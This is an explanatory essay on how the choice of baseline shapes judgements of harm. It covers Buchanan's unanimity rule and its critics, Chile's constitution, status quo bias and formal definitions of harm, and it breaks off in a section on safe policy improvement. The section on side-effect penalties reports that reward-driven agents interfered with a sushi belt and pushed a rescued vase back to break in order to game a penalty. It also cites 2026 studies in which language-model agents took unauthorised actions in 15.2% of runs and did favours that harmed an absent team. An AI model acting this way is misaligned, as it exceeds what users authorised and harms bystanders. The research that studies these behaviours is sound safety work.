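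Buchanan also thought that agreement could correct an unfair status quo. In his example, A and B would end up with 10 and 2 units of goods if they fought. They agree to disarm, and each gains 5 units, which leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a fight would now leave them with 6 each. His 15 units no longer look secure, so he may accept a new division of 13 and 9 to keep the peace.

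But B gains only because B has become more dangerous. If B had stayed weak, A would have had no reason to give up anything, however little B had. Buchanan acknowledged that favoured people may refuse to give anything up, especially if they control the government. He expected law and order to decay in that case, which is a reason for the favoured to compromise but offers little remedy to anyone else.

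### Unequal options and unequal people

Critics often say that a unanimity rule "privileges the status quo". Munger and Vanberg distinguish two complaints that critics tend to conflate when they use that phrase. The first is that the rule treats alternatives unequally, because the status quo needs fewer supporters than anything that might replace it. The second is that it treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can impose it on everyone else.

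Both complaints apply to any rule that demands more than a simple majority. In Munger and Vanberg's example, five people vote under a two-thirds rule. Three prefer the alternative and two prefer the status quo. The alternative needs four votes, so the two who oppose change defeat the three who want it. If everyone's preferences were reversed, a rule that treated the options alike would choose the alternative, which would now have the same two votes that won for the status quo before. Instead the status quo wins again, because it needs only two votes to survive while the alternative needs four to replace it. Under unanimity, the status quo would need one vote and the alternative five.

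The example proves the complaint about alternatives but not the one about people, because every voter has one vote and the result would be the same if any two of them exchanged ballots. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and lets one extra supporter break a tie. A two-thirds rule still treats voters alike, and the only condition it fails is treating the options alike.

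Favoring the default creates inequality between people when the same people benefit from it every time. Five friends who vote each week on whether to try a new restaurant may take turns being the minority that blocks the change, but landlords who vote on grain tariffs will have the same interest in every vote.

### When doing nothing is also a decision

Warren Samuels, an economist who studied how law and markets shape each other, pressed the complaint about people in a long exchange with Buchanan during the 1970s. The exchange began with an American Supreme Court case, Miller v. Schoene (1928), which Petach recounts in *Whose State and Whose Economy?*. Cedar rust is a fungus that spends one phase of its life on red cedars, without hurting them, and the next on apple trees, where it attacks the leaves and fruit. A Virginia law of 1914 let a state official destroy red cedars within two miles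 of an orchard without compensating the cedars' owners, who sued and lost. The Court reasoned that doing nothing and letting the rust spread through the orchards would have been "no less a choice" by the state.

Samuels concluded that the state could not use unanimity as a guide, because the cedar owners would not consent to the law and the orchard owners would not consent to going without it. Buchanan replied that the two sides might have bargained, and that no one could claim the law was efficient if it left the cedar owners uncompensated.

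Bargaining doesn't fully answer Samuels. Suppose the cedars are worth $1,000 to their owners and the rust would do $5,000 of damage. If the cedar owners have a right to keep their trees, the orchard owners can pay them $2,000 to cut them down, and both sides gain. If the orchard owners have a right to be free of rust, the cedar owners will cut down the trees and bear the loss, since keeping them would mean paying at least $5,000. The cedars are cut down in both cases, but the starting rights determine who bears the cost. A rule that protects everyone's starting position provides no basis for deciding what those rights should have been.

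Samuels thought that requiring unanimity lets the privileged "hold out and perpetuate themselves" by refusing consent. He added that it restrains only losses caused by changes in the law. A company can close a factory, or replace its staff with software, without asking the people it makes worse off, but a law to help those people would need the company's agreement. Samuels (2004), in *The Status of the Status Quo*, found the same bias in how economists use "rent seeking", their term for spending money to obtain income through political favours instead of production. He argued that if economists call every effort to change the law wasteful, they favour the people whom existing law benefits.

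The British philosopher Brian Barry criticised Buchanan and Tullock in *Political Argument* (1965). His later essay *Is Democracy Special?* (1979) describes five people sharing a railway compartment that the company has labelled neither "smoking" nor "no smoking". Some want to smoke and the others object. A single objector can prevent smoking if it requires everyone's agreement, but a single smoker can prevent a ban if the ban requires everyone's agreement. Neither default is neutral, and Barry thought a majority vote was the natural solution in so simple a case.

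Buchanan and Tullock used the example of smoke from a factory chimney. They argued that if the smoke really harms the neighbours, then, leaving aside the cost of organising, everyone could agree to some scheme that taxes the neighbours to subsidise a smoke filter for the factory. If no such scheme is possible, the harm is "only apparent and not real". By that standard, people who choke on the smoke but can't afford their share of a filter have suffered no real harm. Requiring unanimous agreement also means the victims must pay the polluter, because the status quo already includes the smoke.

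Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, concluded that government by consensus is "logically unattainable". A government that leaves a matter alone has still chosen a policy, and somebody will usually object to it. Rae also calculated how rarely a policy in a large society harms nobody. If each of n citizens independently has a probability p of suffering harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk for each of 1,000 people, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. The formula also applies to a policy of changing nothing. Rae noted that a strict consent rule would also entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went hungry.

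Amartya Sen had made a related point in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). A society in which some people starve while others live in luxury can be Pareto-optimal if feeding the starving would reduce the luxury at all. Sen wrote that such a society could be "perfectly disgusting". A unanimity rule stops reform once a society is Pareto-optimal, because every further change has a loser who can refuse it.

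Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, applied the argument to courts in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Sunstein thought the judges' mistake was to treat the wages, hours and property that existing law had produced as natural, whereas critics usually accuse them of meddling in a matter for legislators. The judges therefore saw leaving these arrangements alone as neutral and changing them as taking from employers to give to workers. But government also makes the law of property and contract, and enforces it through courts and police. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage for women. It had changed its baseline, and now described the lack of a minimum wage as in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers.

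Sunstein's argument establishes that using "what exists now" as a baseline needs a defence like any other choice, though it doesn't establish which baseline is right. This applies to a safety evaluator who picks the incumbent as the standard because it is already in place.

### The defenders' answers

Buchanan denied that he was defending the status quo, and wrote that almost everyone would privately prefer something else. Viktor Vanberg has developed this reply by distinguishing the status quo as the unavoidable starting point of any change from the status quo as something that deserves approval. Revolutionaries have to start from existing arrangements as much as conservatives do.

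The distinction clears Buchanan of complacency, but the fact that change must start from the status quo doesn't justify letting anyone veto that change. To justify the veto, Buchanan also needs his premise that basic rights may change only by agreement. His critics reject that premise when the rights came from conquest or fraud.

Munger and Vanberg respond that critics who say the status quo has no claim to respect need a "measuring stick" for judging which changes are legitimate. Buchanan gave the status quo its special position because he doubted that anyone could supply a measure independent of people's agreement. Samuels's answer was that unanimity is itself a standard that somebody chose, so Buchanan can't reject other standards merely because they rest on values. Munger and Vanberg's demand still has force against critics who propose no standard of their own, but it has less in matters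 of safety, where nearly everyone already agrees that deaths and wrongly refused benefits are bad, even if they disagree about how to weigh them.

The remaining defence of the status quo is that it provides stability. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan argued that rules let people predict what others will do, so every change of rules destroys information. Munger and Vanberg cite Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), in which the Supreme Court kept the constitutional right to abortion partly because a generation had planned their lives around it. The Court overruled Casey in 2022. Expectations are a good reason for advance notice, gradual change and some compensation, but a weak reason for a permanent veto on change, because people who have long suffered under a rule have had to plan their lives around it too.

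### Chile's inherited constitution

Chile is a test case for these arguments because its constitution gave a minority the means to block its reform. Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote the constitution and won approval for it in a 1980 plebiscite held without electoral registers. The original text gave the armed forces and police four of the seven votes on a National Security Council and provided for appointed senators. The electoral law gave each district two seats and let the second-placed list take one of them unless the first list won twice as many votes.

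When democracy returned to Chile, the centre-left coalition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats. Nine appointed senators turned that majority into a minority of 22 out of 47, and important constitutional amendments needed at least three-fifths. In 1989 the opposition had accepted a negotiated package of amendments that left much of this in place, and voters had approved it overwhelmingly. This was a kind of agreement, but it was made while the other side still had the army. Munger and Vanberg quote the political scientist Barry Weingast's observation that groups often accept provisions biased against them because refusing could ruin the chance of democracy.

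Reformers abolished the appointed seats only in 2005. By then those seats no longer reliably favoured the right, because elected centre-left presidents had gained influence over who filled them. This fits Buchanan's prediction that privileged people give way once they expect their advantage to fade. It also shows the harm that waiting for them can do, since elected governments had spent fifteen years under rules that a dictatorship had designed to restrain them.

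Chile's later votes give the critics less support. After mass protests, 78% of voters in 2020 chose to have a new constitution drafted. In 2022, 62% rejected a draft from a convention dominated by the left, and in 2023 about 56% rejected a draft from a council dominated by the right. A simple majority could have adopted either draft, so the old constitution did not survive because of a minority veto. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in the later votes, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a large majority voted against the status quo and neither proposed replacement won a majority, which is roughly the problem that Munger and Vanberg say critics must face.

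### Attachment to what exists

Buchanan's test assumes that a person who refuses a change has judged it to be worse, but experiments suggest that people may refuse for other reasons. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave 486 students questionnaires with hypothetical decisions. In one, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version, in which the inheritance came as cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant.

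Options tended to be more popular when the questionnaire presented them as the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of the effect with a hypothetical election. Their estimates imply that if two candidates would split the vote evenly with neither as the incumbent, making one the incumbent would give that candidate a 59% to 41% win. With four candidates who would each get 25%, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%. The advantage grows relative to the neutral share as the number of options rises. The participants were students with no money at stake, but the same article found similar inertia in real employees' choices of health plans and pension investments.

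These results weaken the inference from "people refuse to change" to "the change would hurt them". They don't show that any particular refusal is a mistake, because a person may have good reasons for it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to tell mistaken refusals from justified ones. The test applies to anything that can go up or down, and their main example is human intelligence.

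1. Take someone who thinks that raising the quantity would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would also be bad.
3. If the answer is yes, the person is implying that the present level is at least a local optimum, better than anything slightly above or below it.
4. Ask for a reason why it should be. If the person has none, suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a hospital sends 10% of its patients with skin complaints to a specialist, and a new system would send 12%. The doctors object that this is too many. If they would also object to 8%, they need to explain why 10% is right. They may well have a reason, such as having exactly enough specialists for 10%. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of reason, including the burdens of the transition, the risk of unforeseen effects and the possibility that evolution has optimized a human trait.

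They also devised a double reversal test for people who appeal to such costs and risks. In the test, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and a safe gene therapy would raise it by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would accept the therapy to keep their current intelligence. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless they undo the therapy. Someone who would not undo it apparently thinks the higher level is better, and so has a strong prima facie reason to favour the therapy even if there had never been a chemical.

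In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel denies that a preference for the status quo is always irrational. He argues that if rationality only requires people's preferences to fit their own desires, someone who simply cares about keeping what exists cannot plausibly be called irrational. And if there are objective reasons for preferences, we may have a special reason to preserve valuable things that already exist.

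The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended that last idea in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought people have reason to cherish particular valuable things, not just the amount of value in the world. Someone who could melt down a fine statue to cast a slightly finer one has a reason to leave it alone. The reversal test barely applies here, since the owner is defending this particular statue rather than claiming that the current amount of beauty is optimal.

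Cohen's argument doesn't help people defend an unjust arrangement they benefit from, because he wanted to conserve only what has intrinsic value and he held that injustice has none. An error rate has no intrinsic value either. A patient's long relationship with her doctor may have it, and a system that replaced the doctor could destroy that relationship while doing no worse on every measure of accuracy. Cohen's conservatism therefore supports counting such losses as harms in a relative test, but not keeping a harm because it is old.

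### Who can use the veto

A no-losers rule protects vulnerable people when a change would take something they badly need, they can't leave, and nobody can make up the loss afterwards. People who can leave have a defence that doesn't depend on the rule. A contributor to the online forum Liberty Matters (2013) points out that members of a voluntary association can give up their veto over particular reforms because they can still quit if a reform is bad enough, whereas most people never chose to join the state they live under. Someone who depends on a public agency for her income likewise can't take her claim elsewhere if the agency adopts a system that wrongly refuses her more often, and savings for taxpayers do nothing for her. A veto, or a test that stands in for it, forces the agency to consider a loss that it would otherwise impose without consequence to itself.

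The same rule works badly when the losers' advantage consists of harm to other people. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing. Under a rule that takes existing holdings as its baseline, the owners are the losers, and the freedom of the people they enslaved is a gain for which someone should pay them. Abolition might not have passed Parliament without the payment, but that is a practical reason to pay and doesn't show that the owners had a right to refuse abolition.

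Most cases are less stark, and the people who would lose from a change have done nothing wrong. It then helps to compare their position after the change with that of the people a veto would leave in harm. Under the reform that a strict group rule blocked, for example, the losers in group A would still have belonged to the safer group. This doesn't excuse every loss, least of all a death, but it weakens the case for letting the safer group veto the change. If the losers would end up worse off than everyone else, their objection deserves much more weight.

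A no-losers rule gives a veto only to people who have something to lose, so some people can't use it. Under the rule, a patient who has never been able to see a dermatologist loses nothing when a hospital rejects a tool that would have found her cancer, because the rejection leaves her where she was before.

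## Formal definitions of harm and the choice of baseline

The patient whose hospital rejected the cancer tool is no worse off than before, but she may have died when the tool would have saved her. Computer scientists have defined harm precisely enough to calculate it, but someone has to choose the baseline first.

### Four baselines

An evaluator can compare a new system with at least four things:

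- a snapshot, which is the state of affairs today
- a projection of what would happen from now on without the system
- the best available alternative, meaning whichever other option would do the least harm
- what the people affected are owed, whether or not they have ever had it.

Suppose an activity kills 100 people this year. Next year, it would kill 90 without a new AI system, because of improvements already under way, and 95 with the system. A different reform would reduce deaths to 80, and a fair standard would allow no more than 60.

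| Baseline | Deaths | Result for a system with 95 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of this year | 100 | Passes by 5 |
| Projection without the system | 90 | Fails by 5 |
| Best available alternative | 80 | Fails by 15 |
| What people are owed | 60 | Fails by 35 |

The developer could truthfully report that deaths fell after the launch, even though the launch caused five extra deaths. The system would fail the third test even if nobody had thought of the other reform, because doing without the system is also an option, so the best alternative can never be worse than 90 deaths.

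Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a projection as their baseline. Their "baseline value" is the value people can expect if nobody deploys an AI agent, including the improvements they would go on making by themselves, and anything lower counts as detrimental. In their toy example, the world is a position on a grid with one very good square and one very bad one, and people gradually move it towards the good one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from expected improvement. An agent that froze the world in its starting position would pass a snapshot test, but the expected improvement would be lost. Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe by how far an agent lowers value from the baseline towards that of a world arranged without regard to what people want, which is zero here, so freezing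 the world goes 47% of the way. They chose the settings for illustration, so the exact share means little, but the same kind of loss occurs wherever things were already getting better.

The snapshot's main advantage is that it can be measured. Once the system is launched, nobody will observe the 90 deaths, because they are the deaths that would have happened without it.

### Comparing with a default action

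The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They replaced "without it" with a default action ā, which the evaluator has to specify. If someone takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

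h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* under ā, given a, x and y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have produced for the same person, and U measures how good an outcome is for her. The "max" ensures that only losses count as harm. A matching formula adds up the gains as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so comparing survival rates does not distinguish them. If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. It also saves more patients who would otherwise have died,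 40% of all patients against 30% for Treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points for both, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

Richens and colleagues suggest choosing between actions by subtracting a penalty of λ times the harm from each action's score. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ, which matches doctors' preference. Calculating the harm requires a causal model as well as outcome data, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

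The measured harm can change with the choice of default action. Imagine that a patient dies untreated after a passer-by with no duty of care walks past. The natural default is no treatment, which is what happened, so the harm is zero. If the passer-by were instead a doctor whose clinical guidelines required Treatment 1, the default would be Treatment 1. That treatment would have given the patient a 60% chance of a cure, so the expected harm is 0.6 of a life, even though the doctor did the same thing as the passer-by, with the same result. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard questions about harm as ambiguous without a specified default. In this example the doctor's duty determines the default, so calculating the harm requires first judging what the patient was owed.

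### Comparing with a default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, a level of well-being d that need not be the result of any particular action. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for her than d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

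The second condition prevents every outcome from counting as harm when the standard is unreachable. A surgeon who can give only temporary relief from an incurable disease leaves the patient below full health, but does not harm her if no alternative would have done better.

Whether a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter depends on the default. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, a reasonable default includes the tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default excludes it, so the same behaviour harms no one. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength, but it could lock in bad treatment. People whom a process has always treated badly may expect very little, and if the default follows their expectations, continuing to treat them badly would not count as harm.

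Beckers and colleagues also describe a dispute that could arise under any relative test of medical AI. A system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and she dies. The hospital and her family agree that she would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. The family compares her death with the life she would probably have had. Under the definition, they disagree about which default to use, and the definition doesn't settle that question. The hospital has a good argument for using the system, but not for denying that the system harmed this patient. It could keep the system and still compensate the family.

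Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another of their examples, an automated car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more. The manufacturer considers only those two options and concludes that the car spared him a worse injury. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If alerting him counts as an alternative, and he would in fact have steered clear, the car caused him what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm. A developer can therefore make a system look harmless by leaving out better alternatives.

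The two definitions also differ on whether someone who would have died anyway was harmed. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Under a simple counterfactual comparison, the bombing does no harm, because the refugees die either way. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets them hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. With that fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the bombing harmed them. This matters for relative tests because a developer could otherwise excuse a death by arguing that the incumbent would have killed the same person.

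Richens and colleagues answer that their method can also measure an action's direct harm, which excludes its effects on what others do. They then offer a counterexample to the causal definition. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The causal definition holds fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded. Each definition requires judgement about which facts to hold fixed.

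### When the default is the status quo

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), measures harm roughly by how far an outcome falls short of the default. One of its examples shows how a default can lock in the status quo. A patient can stay on a medicine that keeps her stable (utility 0.5) or have an operation that either cures her (utility 1) or kills her (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 2%.

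| Default utility | Expected harm of the medicine | Expected harm of the operation | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full health) | 0.50 | 0.02 | Operation |
| 0.5 (her current state) | 0 | 0.01 | Medicine |

If the default is the patient's current state, the medicine is preferable however small the risk of the operation, because a cure does not count in the operation's favor. Beckers and colleagues think this default is reasonable for someone who has grown used to the medicine and considers her present health good enough. It would be a poor default for a hospital to impose on patients who do not feel that way.

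The same kind of default can also protect people. In one thought experiment, five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Counting only lives would favour killing him. If everyone's current state of health is the default, killing him harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. Most people would agree, even if they thought the hospital should do much more for the five in other ways.

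Beckers and colleagues make a similar complaint about using no treatment as the default action when comparing the two treatments above. A hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody, and would look better than one that used Treatment 2. This is a strong objection to minimising harm alone, but it is weaker against Richens and colleagues, who also count benefit. By their formula, no treatment scores 0.5, so it beats Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. That means weighting each unit of harm more than four times as heavily as a unit of benefit. Beckers and colleagues instead take recovery as the default and compare all the options at once, and find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues found 0% and 10%. Treatment 1's 16% are the patients who die after it but would have survived Treatment 2.

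### Equal totals and identifiable groups

*Quantifying Harm* also considers how to combine harms to different people. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. If one policy's victims are effectively random and the other's all come from one poor minority, most people would judge the policies very differently, although the total harm is the same. People also distinguish between a policy that is certain to harm one particular person and one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

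To reflect this, Beckers and colleagues add a fixed penalty to the total harm if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set threshold. Their rule can be applied to both proposals from the earlier example of 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, with a correct decision as everyone's default, a threshold of 10 percentage points and a penalty equal to 50 errors. The replacement that cut total errors from 100 to 80 left group B with an error rate of 20%, 12 points above the average, so it scores 130, which is worse than the old process's 100. The reform that a strict group rule blocked started from a process that already put group B 20 points above the average. That process scores 150, and the reform improves the score to 68.

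The rule works here because it applies the same standard to the old process and the new one. It still would not reject a system that copied the old 5% and 30% error rates, since both would score 150. Someone must also list the groups in advance, and the penalty is the same whether a group is 11 or 40 points above the average. If every option triggers the penalty, the comparison again depends only on the plain sums.

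### Penalties for an AI agent's side effects

Designers of AI agents face the choice of baseline in a very literal form. Many agents learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and a designer who rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room can't list everything it should leave alone on the way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − weight × distance from the baseline

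*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in simple grid worlds, and later researchers have built on that comparison.

**The starting state** is a snapshot of the world when the agent begins. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised for a change somebody else made. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, and agents did so under two of the three distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested. The penalty caused this interference, since agents without it usually left the sushi alone.

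The **inaction** baseline compares the world with a projection in which the agent never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that projection, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the projection, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the agent loses one point per step for the deviation and 15 steps remain, it scores 35 by leaving the vase safe and almost 50 by collecting its reward and putting the vase back to break. Under most versions of the penalty, agents learned to put the vase back, because the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. A test that counted only harm would not penalise the agent for saving the vase.

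**Stepwise inaction** compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent incurs a penalty for each change once and gains nothing by reversing it later. To detect delayed damage, such as a vase breaking after being dropped from a tall building, the designer also has to simulate each action's later effects. Agents with this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds.

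Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later found a case where the stepwise inaction baseline fails. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A safety reviewer who compares each release of a product only with the previous one can similarly overlook harm that an earlier release set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, but others still disagree. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction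 because it penalizes each effect only once.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that a good baseline would let an agent undo the steps it took to complete a task, such as opening a door, but not the task's intended result, such as rescuing a vase. No baseline at the time did both. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that undoing a recent change is often harmless, but undoing an old one may hurt people who have since made decisions based on it.

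Doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A stepwise baseline would include that crash, so the agent would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues state that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may not be safe. A low penalty therefore shows that the agent added little harm, but the result may still be unacceptable. Lindner and colleagues point out that these penalties also assume that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. The penalties would discourage an agent from capturing carbon dioxide even if it found a free way to do so.

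Tests on language models show that the problem arises in practice. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut the harmful share of these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses what the user authorised as its baseline, which avoids the need for counterfactual worlds. It tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and agents took unauthorised actions with side effects in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Even among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included unauthorised changes. This baseline is close to what people are owed, and evaluators can check it from a record of the agent's actions. But it covers only what the user is owed, and a user can authorise an action that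 harms someone else.

### The risks of standing still

The projection in the first example was better than the snapshot, but a projection can also be worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, borrows a phrase from the writer Lewis Anslow to criticise the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". Its main example is the movement against nuclear power. Demand for energy kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal, even though the movement did not campaign for coal. The essay similarly argues that stopping AI development would not stop people from using existing systems to spread disinformation or automate jobs, and would give up productivity gains that could pay for support such as a universal basic income.

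Suppose that deaths would rise from 100 this year to 110 next year without a new system, but only to 105 with it. The system passes if the baseline is the projection for next year without it. An evaluator who insisted on a snapshot of this year as the baseline would reject the system and let five more people die, which is a good reason not to treat rejection as free of risk.

A worsening projection is a weaker reason to approve the system. The essay concedes that neither choice is safe and that people can reasonably disagree about which carries more risk. The projection also shows only that the system is better than doing nothing. If another reform would hold deaths to 80, the evaluator should prefer that reform. Similarly, a country could have used less coal by building other power sources or wasting less energy. Forecasts from a developer seeking approval create a further problem, because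 the worse the forecast, the more harm the system can do and still pass. After the launch, nobody can check how many people would have died without it.

The argument also depends on whether people can reverse the decision. In this example, waiting a year to approve the system leads to five more deaths. If evaluators approve it now and it turns out to be much more dangerous than expected, the harm depends on how quickly its operators can withdraw it. The case against waiting is therefore stronger for systems that operators can monitor and switch off than for those whose effects nobody could undo.

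## Algorithms that guarantee results no worse than current policy

An organisation can sometimes find out whether a new policy is better without trying it on people, by using records it already holds of the old policy's decisions and their results. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have designed algorithms that learn a new policy from such records and guarantee, with a stated confidence, that it will do no worse than the old one. They call this safe policy improvement.

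### What the guarantee promises

A policy, in this field, is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each situation, or state. A clinic's policy might be to give 80% of patients with a certain condition drug A and the rest drug B. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, write the guarantee as

P( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

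The new policy is π, and π_b is the baseline policy that produced the records. M* is the true environment, meaning the actual chances that each action leads to each result. The expected return ρ is the average total reward that a policy earns, with rewards further in the future counting for less. The margin is ζ, and δ is the accepted chance that the new policy falls short by more than the margin. (The earlier formula for relative tests used δ for the margin itself.)

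The probability in this formula is over the records the clinic might have collected. If δ is 5% and the clinic repeatedly collected fresh records and reran the algorithm, at most one in twenty of the resulting policies would miss the margin. This does not mean that a particular patient has a 95% chance of doing as well as before. The return is also an average over all patients, so gains for some can mask losses for others.

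The technical difficulty is that the records contain few examples of some choices. Suppose drug A cured 800 of 1,000 patients with a certain condition, while only three such patients received drug B and all three recovered. An algorithm that compares only the observed cure rates will switch all these patients to B. But if B's true cure rate were 60%, below A's 80%, three out of three patients would still recover 22% of the time. Simão and colleagues cite earlier work in which the data for even very small tasks almost always lacked examples of some combination of state and action, and standard algorithms returned policies that performed terribly.

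### From testing whole policies to copying the baseline

Philip Thomas and two colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Their method chooses a candidate policy using some of the records and estimates its return using the rest. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval is high enough. The estimate uses importance sampling, which gives extra weight to past cases where the baseline did what the candidate would do. If the baseline chose between two treatments by coin toss and the candidate always picks the first, each matching case counts twice. Over ten decisions, only one patient history in 1,024 matches throughout, and it counts 1,024 times, so a single unusual patient can greatly change the estimate.

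Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, objected that existing methods either adopted a new policy everywhere or kept the old one everywhere. They wanted to change decisions where the evidence was good and fall back on the baseline elsewhere. Their method considers every environment M that is compatible with the records and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed gain:

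choose π to maximise the minimum over M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)]

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy can never score less than zero. The formula compares both policies in the same environment, which makes it less cautious than the usual test. For example, the records might be consistent with two environments. The old policy earns 10 in one and 5 in the other, and the new policy earns 12 and 7. The new policy is better by 2 in both, but the usual test rejects it because its worst result, 7, is lower than the old policy's best, 10. That test would reject even the old policy, because its worst result, 5, is also lower than 10.

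Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy by their formula is NP-hard, and that even computing the guaranteed gain of a given policy is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for either problem would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems, and nobody has found one. The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then the same in every environment under consideration. They therefore suggest an approximation that treats those effects as known. They argue that the records usually come from running the baseline, so they contain plenty of examples of what it does. The approximation is less reliable for states that the baseline rarely meets.

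In 2019 Romain Laroche and colleagues introduced a simpler method, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If an action has fewer examples than a chosen threshold, the new policy must take it with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm may redistribute the remaining probability among actions with enough examples.

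The table shows how the rule applies to two conditions that a clinic treats the same way. The threshold is 50 examples, and drug B is in fact the best treatment for both conditions.

| | Baseline | Common condition: records | Common condition: new policy | Rare condition: records | Rare condition: new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80% | 800 | 0% | 16 | 80% |
| Drug B | 19% | 190 | 99% | 4 | 19% |
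| Drug C | 1% | 10 | 1% | 0 | 1% |

Patients with the common condition nearly all move to the better drug. Patients with the rare condition see no change.

SPIBB comes with a proof that it satisfies the guarantee for a particular margin:

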